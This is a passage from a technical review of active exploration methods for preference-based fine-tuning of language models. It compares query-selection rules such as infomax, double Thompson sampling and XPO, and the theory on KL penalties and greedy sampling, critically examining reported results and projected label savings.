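| Best-of-N | Active | Policy and ensemble, with ensemble-made labels | Highest |
| Best-of-N, original model | Active | Ensemble only | Stopped improving |

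Active exploration helped even without the ensemble's labels, so the extra training from those labels can't account for the whole saving. Adding the labels brought a further gain. The version in the last row, which copies the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once the ensemble had converged, because its language model could not learn to write better candidate responses.

None of the seven versions replaces the ensemble with a single reward model. The active versions choose from 20 responses and the passive ones don't choose, so some of the gain could come from having any reasonable reward model select the pair. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a single reward model with their Boltzmann rule and found that the ensemble did much better, but they kept the policy frozen.

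### The best rule depends on the goal

Liu and colleagues then compared double Thompson sampling, the mixed rule and a pure-uncertainty rule, again at one billion parameters. They measured the win rate of the responses shown to the rater during training, which matters for a live product, and the win rate of the current policy on separate prompts, which matters to a developer paying for labels.

Double Thompson sampling showed the rater the best responses and the pure-uncertainty rule showed the worst, consistent with the regrets in the worked example. But the trained policy improved fastest with the mixed rule, followed by the pure-uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling.

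For live users, the evidence favours comparing promising responses. For paid raters, it favours comparing a promising response with an uncertain one, though that evidence comes from one small model, one task and a rater that never contradicts itself.

The pure-uncertainty rule differed slightly from infomax because it used the variance of the difference in rewards instead of the variance of the predicted preference. In the worked example, it would also choose C and D. But it would rate A against D well above A against B (3.1 compared with 0.5), even though every ensemble member gives A at least an 82% chance of beating D. It therefore uses more labels on pairs whose winner is already predictable, and true infomax might have come closer to the mixed rule. Asghari and colleagues later chose infomax for a system in which the policy also learns.

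### Why similar responses teach a policy little

The most important difference from the 2024 test is probably what the labels were for. There, they trained only a reward model. In SEA, each pair also trains the policy directly, and Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling suffers because its two responses are too similar to produce large gradients. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this can happen:

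$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\Big]$$

If the two texts are nearly the same, changes that make one more likely also make the other more likely. The two terms in the bracket then almost cancel, and the policy barely changes.

Two responses can also be equally good but worded very differently, so that their gradients don't cancel but a noisy rater's labels average out. At the start of training, when $h$ is zero, the average push towards the better response is proportional to its chance of being preferred minus one half. That is 0.05 for a reward difference of 0.2 and 0.45, nine times as much, for a difference of 3. Skywork always picked the response it scored higher, so this noise can't explain Liu and colleagues' result. But it would affect human labels, so double Thompson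 sampling might do worse with human raters than it did in their test.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports the general point. Across 21 preference datasets, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses strongly predicted how much a model improved, and the largest gains required a minimum gap.

This makes the comparison of the three rules harder to interpret. In the worked example, the average difference in reward between the two responses is 0.6 for double Thompson sampling, about 1.5 for the mixed rule and 3.0 for infomax. The mixed rule may have trained a better policy because its labels were more informative about the reward, or just because its pairs differed more in reward.

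Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters and used each rule to pick one pair per prompt. A large language model scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response in each pair became the preferred one. They then used each rule's dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Their own rule, double reversed Thompson sampling, pairs the best response under one random draw with the worst under another.

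| Rule | Average score of chosen response | Average score of rejected response | Gain from DPO | Gain in reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |

A rule for choosing pairs can work well for training a reward model but poorly for training a policy. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, and the policy learned less than it did from random pairs. Infomax did no better with DPO. It mostly picked small models whose quality was hard to predict, so even the preferred responses in its pairs were mediocre. For training a reward model, infomax clearly beat double Thompson sampling and differed from random pairs by less than 0.02,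 which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise on that test.

The result doesn't transfer directly to SEA. A pool with both tiny and very large models contains much wider gaps than 20 samples from one policy, and Melikidze and colleagues didn't test the mixed rule. Their version of double Thompson sampling also draws each response's reward separately, from a range around the ensemble's average, when it should take all the rewards from one member. In the worked example, that could rank C first, though no member ranks it first. The loss also matters, since double Thompson sampling and random pairs did much better with IPO and another loss, SimPO, than with DPO, although they needed large datasets.

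### A language model as the rater

In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced Skywork with GPT-4o-mini, which judged the pairs from written instructions. SEA again learned fastest and finished with the best policy, but the order of the other methods changed. APL started quickly, but passive training later overtook it. XPO was unstable at first but finished ahead of passive training. With Skywork as the rater and a one-billion-parameter policy, APL had done better than XPO. A ranking of exploration methods from one simulated rater may therefore not hold for another, let alone for human raters.

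## What happens when the language model is updated along with the reward model?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind update the language model after every batch of labels. Using infomax to choose queries, their system matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. They project a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels.

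The policy is a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The prompts come from an internal Google collection and cover writing, coding, summarising, reading comprehension, maths and science, a much wider range than the Reddit posts used to test SEA. Of the 202,000 prompts, 200,000 are for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for measuring the final win rates. A simulated rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each training prompt once. With batches of 64, a full run takes 3,125 rounds.

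The policy samples from its five most likely tokens only when it writes responses for the rater. In the win-rate evaluation, both the trained policy and the original model always choose the most likely token. An untrained policy would tie with the original model, so the win rate starts at 50%.

### Four ways to use the labels

The experiment compares four methods:

| Method | What writes the responses | Which two the rater sees | When the models learn |
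|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Two random samples | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the last retraining | Two random samples | From scratch, every 400 batches |
| Online | The current policy | Two at random out of sixteen | After every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | The two out of sixteen with the highest preference variance | After every batch |

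The last method's formula is the infomax rule, which is based only on information. Its name can mislead, because "information-directed" usually describes rules that balance information against regret.

Periodic training improves as the period gets shorter, but it also takes more compute because every retraining uses all the labels so far. With 400 batches per period, the reward model processes about 14,300 batches over a full run, compared with 3,125 for offline training. Retraining after every batch would raise that to 4.9 million. The online methods avoid this by adjusting the existing models slightly each time.

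The periodic method first retrains the language model at 25,600 labels. The headline comparison is at 20,000 labels, when the periodic method is still collecting responses from the original model and so cannot yet differ from offline training.

### One round of the exploring version

Each round has six steps:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the 100 ensemble members predict the preference in all 120 possible pairs. The pair on which their predictions vary most goes to the rater.
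3. The reward model takes one gradient step on the 64 labels. This step changes its main head, which gives a single best estimate of the reward, and the language model underneath.
4. Each ensemble member takes its own step on the same labels, without changing the language model.
5. The policy takes a step on the same 64 prompts. For each prompt it learns from the labelled pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards out of the sixteen.
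6. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts and takes another step. It learns from the best against the worst and the second-best against the second-worst, again by estimated reward. No rater sees these responses.

The ensemble only chooses queries. The policy trains against the main head's estimate and ignores the disagreement between members.

Each ensemble member combines a trained network with a fixed random one (a randomized prior function), and both take the language model's internal representation as input. That representation never changed in the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, but here it shifts with every reward-model step, so a fixed random network can give the same response a different value from one round to the next. The trained networks have to keep correcting for this, and some of the measured disagreement may come from delays in that correction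 rather than from missing labels. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper inside the reward model as future work.

Only a quarter of the policy's training pairs have labels, and the reward model supplies the training signal for every pair, labelled or not. This differs greatly from SEA, where the policy learned from labelled pairs through DPO. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. The best version they found improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with their online method.

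Noise in the labels is one likely reason. If the true chance of preferring a response is 60%, an accurate reward model gives a signal of +0.1 every time. A raw label gives +0.5 or −0.5, and it takes about 24 labels to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.1. A reward model combines information from similar comparisons, so it can give a steadier signal from the same data.

### The policy update

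For a prompt $x$ and an ordered pair of responses $(y, y')$, the policy's weights $\theta_t$ move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta_t = \Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\nabla \ln \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\bar\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted preference, $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, and $y_{<\ell}$ is the part of the response before token $\ell$. The first term provides the training signal for $y$. The update uses each pair in both orders, so both responses get a signal.

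The second term pulls the policy towards an anchor $\bar\theta_t$, which is a moving average of the policy's own past weights:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

If $\eta$ were 0.99, for example, the original weights would make up half of the anchor after 69 rounds and almost none of it by the end of a full run. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the original model.

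A moving reference model matters for rare responses. With the usual penalty for departing from a fixed reference model, one extra unit of reward can raise a response's relative probability only by a fixed factor, which was 7.4 in the earlier example. If the reference model were then reset to the trained model and training started again, the response could gain another factor of 7.4. Seven such cycles would multiply its relative probability by 1.2 million. The real update doesn't follow these exact steps, because the reference model moves continuously and the signal is a preference rather than a reward, but moving the reference model still removes the permanent limit.

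The divergence also puts the anchor first, the reverse of the usual penalty. Suppose the anchor gives one token a 10% chance and another 90%, and the policy cuts the first to one in a million. The penalty is then 1.06, and further cuts would keep raising it. With the policy first, the penalty would be only 0.11, and further cuts would not raise it above that. Putting the anchor first therefore penalizes the policy heavily for dropping an alternative altogether, which should help keep the sixteen responses varied.

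### Why online training collapsed

Without the constant $\epsilon$, online training improves the policy for a while, then performance collapses. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier online algorithms "tank" in the same way. A developer can return to a checkpoint from before the collapse or lower the learning rate to delay it, but in their tests both remedies gave worse results than adding $\epsilon$ to every signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge". With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a pair's signals of +0.23 and −0.23 would become +0.28 and −0.18.

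It isn't obvious why this should help. The nudge makes every sampled response slightly more likely, whether it is good or bad, and if the samples came from the policy's full distribution, this would have no effect on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

But training samples only from the five most likely tokens, so the nudge tends to shift probability towards them and away from all the others.

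This suggests one possible cause of the collapse. Suppose the winner of a pair has a probability of 30%, the loser 50%, and all other responses together 20%. If we treat these as three options in a softmax and take one step of size 1 with signals of +0.23 and −0.23, the share of the other responses rises to 20.5%. With the nudge of 0.05, it stays at 20.0%. Over thousands of steps, small increases like this could move a policy towards text that the reward model has never scored.

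The paper doesn't test this explanation, and there are two reasons to doubt it. When the winner was already the more likely response, the other responses lose probability even without a nudge. Also, the win rate is measured on responses built from the most likely token at each step, so probability shifting to bad tokens wouldn't affect it until a bad token became more likely than every good one.

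### How much comes from exploration?

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the exploring version did best. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also interprets the curves as showing that periodic and plain online training help but don't match the exploring version. A developer would therefore get part of the tenfold saving without building an ensemble. Asghari and colleagues report the saving only relative to offline training. They don't give a comparable figure for exploration over plain online training, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to add an ensemble to an online system.

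The gap between offline and online training also reflects differences other than timing. The online policy learns from the best and worst of sixteen responses, while the offline policy learns from two random ones. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of sixteen are on average about three times as far apart as two random responses, so the online policy gets much clearer signals. The offline method, as described, also has no nudge. It has some protection from collapse because Asghari and colleagues save a checkpoint every 160 batches and keep the one with the highest win rate on the tuning prompts. They tuned all four methods by trial and error, so they may have tried these features offline and found no benefit, but they don't report whether they did.

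The comparison between plain online training and exploration has fewer confounding differences. Both generate sixteen responses per prompt and update the policy in the same way. The exploring version has a larger main head, but a larger head did not improve the other methods. The main remaining difference is how they choose queries.

It is still unclear how much of the benefit depends on measuring uncertainty. The plain version picks its two responses at random, and no version picks them with a single reward model or takes the two most dissimilar texts. Infomax may come close to picking the most dissimilar texts early in training, because before any labels arrive, the ensemble members are random functions of the language model's representation and disagree most about pairs whose representations are far apart.

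The paper's examples of informative pairs come from this untrained ensemble. One prompt asks for the main reason an article gives for a 1933 US order on gold. The least informative pair is two almost identical sentences stating the same reason. Both responses in the most informative pair also give that reason, but one supports it with a list of background points and the other with a quotation from the article. A label on that pair would provide some information about how people like an answer to be supported. A rule that selected pairs only for how different the texts look might well have chosen it too.

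Asghari and colleagues also compare final responses to a word problem whose answer is 50 km. The offline policy sets up the right equation but makes an algebra mistake and concludes that none of the options is correct. The policy trained with exploration gets the answer in two short steps. The researchers say they chose simple, extreme examples to build intuition, so this one doesn't show how often exploration improves the maths.

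Unlike in the earlier studies, using fewer labels did not require generating more text. The online methods generate 32 responses per label, including those to unlabelled prompts, so 20,000 labels take about 640,000 responses. Offline training on 200,000 labels takes about 800,000, half for the queries and half to train the policy. However, the online methods need each batch of labels quickly, because collecting 20,000 takes 313 rounds.

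### The projected thousandfold gain

To project the saving beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fit a curve to the win rates of offline training and another to those of the exploring version. Both have the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The policy ties with the original model at $n = a$. After that, each tenfold increase in labels multiplies the remaining rate of losses by $10^{-b}$. A larger $b$ means that the method makes better use of additional labels.

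Suppose offline training needs $m$ labels to match the exploring version at $n$. Setting the two win rates equal gives

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{a_{\text{off}}}{a_{\text{exp}}}\Big(\frac{n}{a_{\text{exp}}}\Big)^{b_{\text{exp}}/b_{\text{off}} - 1}$$

The saving is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows without limit if exploration has the larger one. The thousandfold figure therefore depends on the ratio of the exponents, which can be roughly estimated from the two savings stated in the paper. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, it must increase 100 times while the labels increase 50 times, which requires exploration's exponent to be about 2.2 times the other.

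Keeping the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and changing only the ratio gives very different projections:

| Ratio of exponents | Saving at 1 million labels | Labels offline training would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 times | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 500 times | 500 million |
| 2.2 | About 1,000 times | About 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 3,500 times | 3.5 billion |

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. For the exploring version, a million labels is at least five times as many as the experiment used, a fairly modest extrapolation. But the claim also requires knowing how offline training would do with a billion labels, 5,000 times as many.

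Small errors in the win rate greatly change a projection over that distance. For illustration, suppose the offline exponent is 0.05 and the offline win rate is 65% at 200,000 labels, which implies 60.7% at 20,000. If the win rate at 20,000 labels were actually 60.3% or 61.2%, the exponent would change by about 10%, and the projected saving at a million labels would be about 470 or 2,600 times, respectively, instead of 1,000.

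Each win rate is an average over 1,000 prompts. If the preference probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, larger than the difference in the example. Points on a curve share some of this error because they use the same prompts, and fitting the curve to many points reduces the rest. But the projected saving could still easily be off by a factor of two or more, even if the curve has the right shape.

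The shape of the curves is a bigger assumption. Both approach a win rate of 100%, but win rates levelled off much lower in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues and in SEA's offline baseline. If the exploring version levelled off before a million labels, the saving would be smaller than projected. If offline training levelled off first, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the saving would be infinite, so the ratio would no longer be a useful measure.

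Offline training is also an unrealistic baseline at that scale. At a dollar per label, a billion labels would cost a billion dollars, and a developer with that budget would surely retrain the policy at some point during collection. A projection that compared against periodic or plain online training would be closer to the choice developers face.

The more cautious claim, that exploration makes additional labels more valuable, would be important even if the thousandfold figure is wrong. Asghari and colleagues cite work by Hou and colleagues (2024) in which large increases in preference data brought only small gains with current methods. A method with a larger exponent would gain more from the extra data. The Weekly Salt considers the measured saving in the simulator solid, but is less confident that the scaling would hold with real annotators, different prompts or stronger starting models.

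### Why infomax this time?

The choice of infomax is surprising because Dwaracherla and colleagues, most of whom also worked on this system, had got better results with double Thompson sampling. The 2026 paper doesn't compare the two rules or explain the change.

An improving policy may make up for infomax's main weakness, its tendency to keep using labels on mediocre responses. As the policy learns, fewer of the candidates are mediocre, so even a rule that selects only for uncertainty mostly compares fairly good responses. The policy also keeps producing responses that are new to the reward model, which may prolong the early phase of learning, where infomax did well in 2024.

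The candidate set is also smaller than in 2024, with sixteen responses per prompt instead of 100, and the responses contain only likely tokens. Infomax searches for extremes, so it has fewer odd responses to find in this set.

How the system uses the labels may matter as much. Melikidze and colleagues found that infomax pairs were good for training a reward model but poor for training a policy with DPO. Here the labels mainly train the reward model, which then selects most of the policy's training pairs. Those pairs include the worst responses as well as the best, so the reward model needs to be accurate on both. Double Thompson sampling would give it few labels on bad responses.

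The closest direct evidence comes from SEA, whose policy also learned during data collection. A rule based only on uncertainty trained that policy better than double Thompson sampling did, but the mixed rule did better than both. Asghari and colleagues report no test of the mixed rule, though it would need only a small change to their system because the ensemble already computes the variance for every pair.

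### Can anyone check the result?

Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. The prompts and the simulated rater are internal to Google, and the description of the method omits the sizes of the nudge and the KL penalty, the anchor's averaging rate, and the learning rates. The nudge could be especially hard to set without guidance, since too small a value might not prevent the collapse and too large a value would reward bad responses along with good ones.

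No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An outside group could still test the main ideas with an openly available policy and rater, such as Gemma and the Skywork reward model that Liu and colleagues used. The numbers would differ, but the group could run infomax, double Thompson sampling and the mixed rule on the same learning policy, along with a version that chooses its queries with a single reward model.

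## Is deliberate exploration needed at all?

Anyone repeating the Google experiment would first have to decide whether the ensemble is worth building. Some theorists argue that the randomness of ordinary sampling doesn't provide enough exploration, so they add a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain. Others have proved that ordinary sampling can be enough when training includes a KL penalty. In two experiments, carefully chosen queries did no better than random ones.

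### Optimism instead of a random draw

The main alternative to Thompson sampling is optimism, which gives every response the benefit of the doubt. An optimistic learner adds a bonus that grows with uncertainty and picks the response with the highest total:

$$y = \arg\max_b \big[\hat r(x,b) + c\, s(x,b)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $s$ is its standard deviation and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. In an earlier example, one response had a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With $c = 1$ the totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so an optimistic learner picks the more uncertain response every time until labels shrink its standard deviation. With $c$ below 0.5, it never picks that response. Thompson sampling picks it 38% of the time and doesn't need $c$. It also varies its choices while waiting for a batch of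 labels, whereas an optimistic learner repeats the same choice.

Zhang and colleagues compute a bonus of this kind from a record of past comparisons. If $\psi$ is the difference between the features of two responses, their bonus is

$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_i \psi_i \psi_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs that raters have already compared and $\gamma$ sets the scale. This is close to the last-layer Bayesian method. With $\lambda = 1$ and features of length 1, 99 comparisons in one direction cut the bonus in that direction to a tenth, while the bonus in an untested direction stays the same.

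To save computation, the practical version trains on old responses instead of fresh samples. For each past comparison, it adds a multiple of $\sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + b\big)$ to the objective that the policy maximises. As printed, this term makes the old response $y'$ more likely, but at the start of training it pushes less when the bonus $b$ is large, which is the opposite of optimism. A minus sign would push the policy away from old responses, and less strongly from the uncertain ones, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

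### A bonus that never measures uncertainty

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, build optimism into the DPO loss without estimating uncertainty at all. Many reward functions fit the labels about equally well, and their method, XPO, leans towards those that promise the highest achievable score. Rewards have no absolute zero, so the promise has to be relative to something, and XPO uses the average reward of the reference policy. The link between rewards and policies that DPO relies on then gives a simple result:

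$$\max_{\pi'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the best policy for the reward function $r$. The right-hand side is large when $\pi$ gives little probability to the responses that the reference policy usually writes. XPO therefore needs only one extra term:

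$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

In each query, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. Minimising the new term makes the reference policy's responses less likely. The DPO loss counteracts this where labels show that those responses are good, so the bonus has the most influence where labels are scarce.

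Xie and colleagues also give the example behind the claim that passive exploration can need exponentially many labels. It has two possible responses, and the reference policy rarely produces the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which passive online DPO can stay at least 1/8 of a unit below the best score through the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labels. That is 6 labels at a $\beta$ of 0.05, 259 at 0.02 and about 134,000 at 0.01. Li and Yan (2025) report in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were around 0.01 and 0.02. The problem goes from negligible to severe between those two values, although the example uses a reference policy designed to cause trouble.

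### Two criticisms of exploration bonuses

Li and colleagues prove that one common form of the bonus has no effect under a KL penalty. This form rewards a high achievable score but doesn't subtract the reference policy's average reward. Adding the same constant to every response's reward therefore increases the bonus without changing the reward model's predicted preferences or the resulting policy. In their experiments, training with this bonus gave exactly the same win rates as training without it. Under some other penalties the bonus is harmful, because it favours responses that the reference policy already produces often.

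This criticism mostly doesn't apply to XPO. Subtracting the reference policy's average removes the free constant, and Li and colleagues agree that XPO's practical loss meets their condition for optimism. To fix the problem, they propose a family of bonuses that includes XPO's as a special case. One of the simplest penalises the policy for the probability it gives to the reference policy's responses. In practice they apply the bonuses only to rejected responses, so that preferred responses don't become less likely.

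They tested three of these bonuses on two language models, with a large reward model as the rater and three rounds of data collection. The win rates below are against the starting model.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| The three new bonuses | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The gains over online DPO are one to three points, reported without margins of error. A test on mathematics showed a larger effect. Li and colleagues trained only on the 12,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two tries, and a program checked the answers. They then gave each trained model sixteen tries at harder problems. Online DPO solved 58% of the OlympiadBench problems and 23% of those from the 2025 AIME, an American competition. The bonuses raised these figures to 65–66% and 28–29%. Passive exploration should struggle most on this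 kind of task, where a good response exists but the model rarely writes it.

These bonuses treat a response as uncertain if the reference policy rarely generates it. But a response may be rare because it is nonsense, and the reward model may already reliably give it a low score. An ensemble can distinguish such responses from those whose reward is uncertain. Li and colleagues say that estimating uncertainty directly generally takes too much computation for large language models, and they cite the SEA system as an example. That objection looks weak for ensembles of heads, which add very little computation to a shared language model.

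Li and Yan instead criticize optimistic learners for often comparing the wrong responses. In their first example, response A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. The learner measures how promising B and C are relative to A, but draws both responses in a query from its current policy. With probability 4/9, its first query leaves out A. The learner then has no data comparing B or C with A, and it optimistically assumes they are much better. The policy learns to produce B and C, and the rater compares them with each other, which provides no information about A.

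If rewards can range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this policy writes A less than once in 22,000 responses. Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, its score stays at least 0.5 below the best score for about 11,000 rounds.

Thompson sampling would avoid this trap if A were among the candidates. Suppose the three rewards have identical, independent normal priors and the labels have shown that B and C are tied. Half of the draws from the posterior would rank A first. But the policy generates the candidates, so an ensemble can't select a response that the policy no longer generates.

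Li and Yan's second example targets XPO's practice of comparing the policy's response with one from the reference policy. The reference policy nearly always writes A, which now has a reward of 0, while B has a reward of 10 and C has 8. B beats A 99.995% of the time and C beats A 99.97% of the time, so the labels give almost no information about whether B or C is better. Any fixed, weak opponent causes the same problem. The proven shortfall is small, though, at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64.

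To fix both problems, Li and Yan draw one response from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy, so the opponent improves along with the learner. They also measure how promising a response is relative to the latest policy. The regret is then of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no exponential factors. This is close to $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is 0.01 and equals $T^{2/3}$ when $\beta$ is 1. The proof assumes a fixed list of responses and no prompts, and they report no experiments.

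### Why a KL penalty can make exploration unnecessary

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop the bonus. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and obtains a label for the pair. It then fits a reward function to all the labels so far and sets the policy to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for that reward function. They call this greedy because the algorithm optimises the estimated reward as if it were correct. The policy still samples its responses at random, so in this report's terms the algorithm explores passively.

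The argument rests on a property of the exact solution. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every possible reward function

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, errors in the reward model can make a response at most 7.4 times rarer than it is under the reference policy. A response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time will then appear, on average, at least once in about 740 samples. People will keep labeling it even if its early labels were unfavorable by chance, and the new labels will eventually correct the reward model's error.

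The penalty also makes errors less harmful. In an ordinary bandit problem, the loss from acting on a wrong estimate can be proportional to the error. With the penalty, Wu and colleagues bound the loss by the squared error in reward differences, times $1/\beta$. Errors typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ labels. Over 20,000 rounds, $1/\sqrt{t}$ adds up to about 281 and its square, $1/t$, to about 10, so the regret grows with $\log T$ rather than $\sqrt{T}$.

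Under the Bradley–Terry model, the proof ends with the bound

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \frac{4}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta)$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The number $N$ counts the candidate reward functions. The number $d$, called the eluder dimension, measures how often new queries can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For a linear reward it is roughly the number of features. (The theorem itself states the smaller factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which doesn't match the last line of the proof.) Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that no reward function can describe, but with a factor that grows as $e^{9/\beta}$.

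The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates, that each conversation has a single turn and that the learner solves both optimisation problems exactly. Its constants are a bigger obstacle. The factor in front of $d$ in the bound is about 80 when $\beta$ is 1, about 1,200 at 0.5 and about 50 billion at 0.1. No policy of this kind can lose more than 40,000 in total over 20,000 rounds, but when $\beta$ is 0.5, the bound already exceeds that with $d$ at 4.

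In simulations with six possible responses and a $\beta$ of 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. It also converged at a $\beta$ of 1/2 and 1/3. With penalties this strong, though, no response can become more than about twenty times rarer than under the reference policy, which made passive exploration easy.

### What changes when the penalty is weak?

The greedy-sampling theorem is consistent with Xie and colleagues' example, since both contain a quantity that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. The example suggests that some exponential factor is necessary, because a greedy learner also can't learn about a response that neither of its two policies generates.

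The strength of the penalty also determines how much a rare response is worth. Suppose the reference policy writes a response with a reward of 1 once in a million tries, and everything else it writes has a reward of 0. The table gives the share of that response in the best policy, and how much of the penalised score a learner loses by never finding it.

| $\beta$ | Share in the best policy | Loss from never finding it |
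|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 0.000003 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | Over 99.99% | 0.72 |

Under a strong penalty, exploration is unnecessary partly because finding a response that the original model almost never writes barely improves the objective. A developer who mainly wants to refine what the model already does can accept that. A developer who wants such rare responses has to weaken the penalty, and passive sampling would then need about a million tries to see such a response once.

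Two papers support this division. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that under a strong penalty, greedy sampling can do well, with a guarantee that does not depend explicitly on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens and the policy concentrates on fewer responses, added exploration can give a better guarantee. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows where the penalty stops helping for a fixed list of $K$ options. Once $1/\beta$ exceeds $\sqrt{T/K}$, regret is again of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With 16 options and 20,000 rounds, that happens when $\beta$ falls below about 0.028. This lower bound on regret also applies to algorithms that explore, so it does not show that exploration would do better there.

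If InstructGPT's rewards spanned one unit, its values would be on the weak side of that boundary. A wider range of rewards weakens the penalty further. If rewards span five units, a $\beta$ of 0.1 has the same effect as a $\beta$ of 0.02 with a one-unit range.

The greedy-sampling theorem also requires a fixed reference policy. Asghari and colleagues let their reference policy change with the trained policy, so a response can become arbitrarily rare over a long run. They also sample from only the five most likely tokens, which rules out many responses. Both choices remove the guarantee that every response keeps appearing, so the theorem doesn't show that their ensemble was unnecessary.

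### Recorded comparisons of summaries

Gleave and Irving found that reward models learned no more from comparisons selected using an ensemble's uncertainty than from random ones. They considered three possible reasons: the uncertainty estimates might be wrong, the rule for using them might be poor, or the available comparisons might all be about equally informative.

They favoured the first explanation because disagreement within the ensemble correlated only weakly with its actual error (at most 0.36). The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so summaries with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. It was much worse at separating the model's own uncertainty from randomness in people's choices. That randomness varied a lot between comparisons, which probably explains why picking the comparison with a prediction closest to 50% didn't help either.

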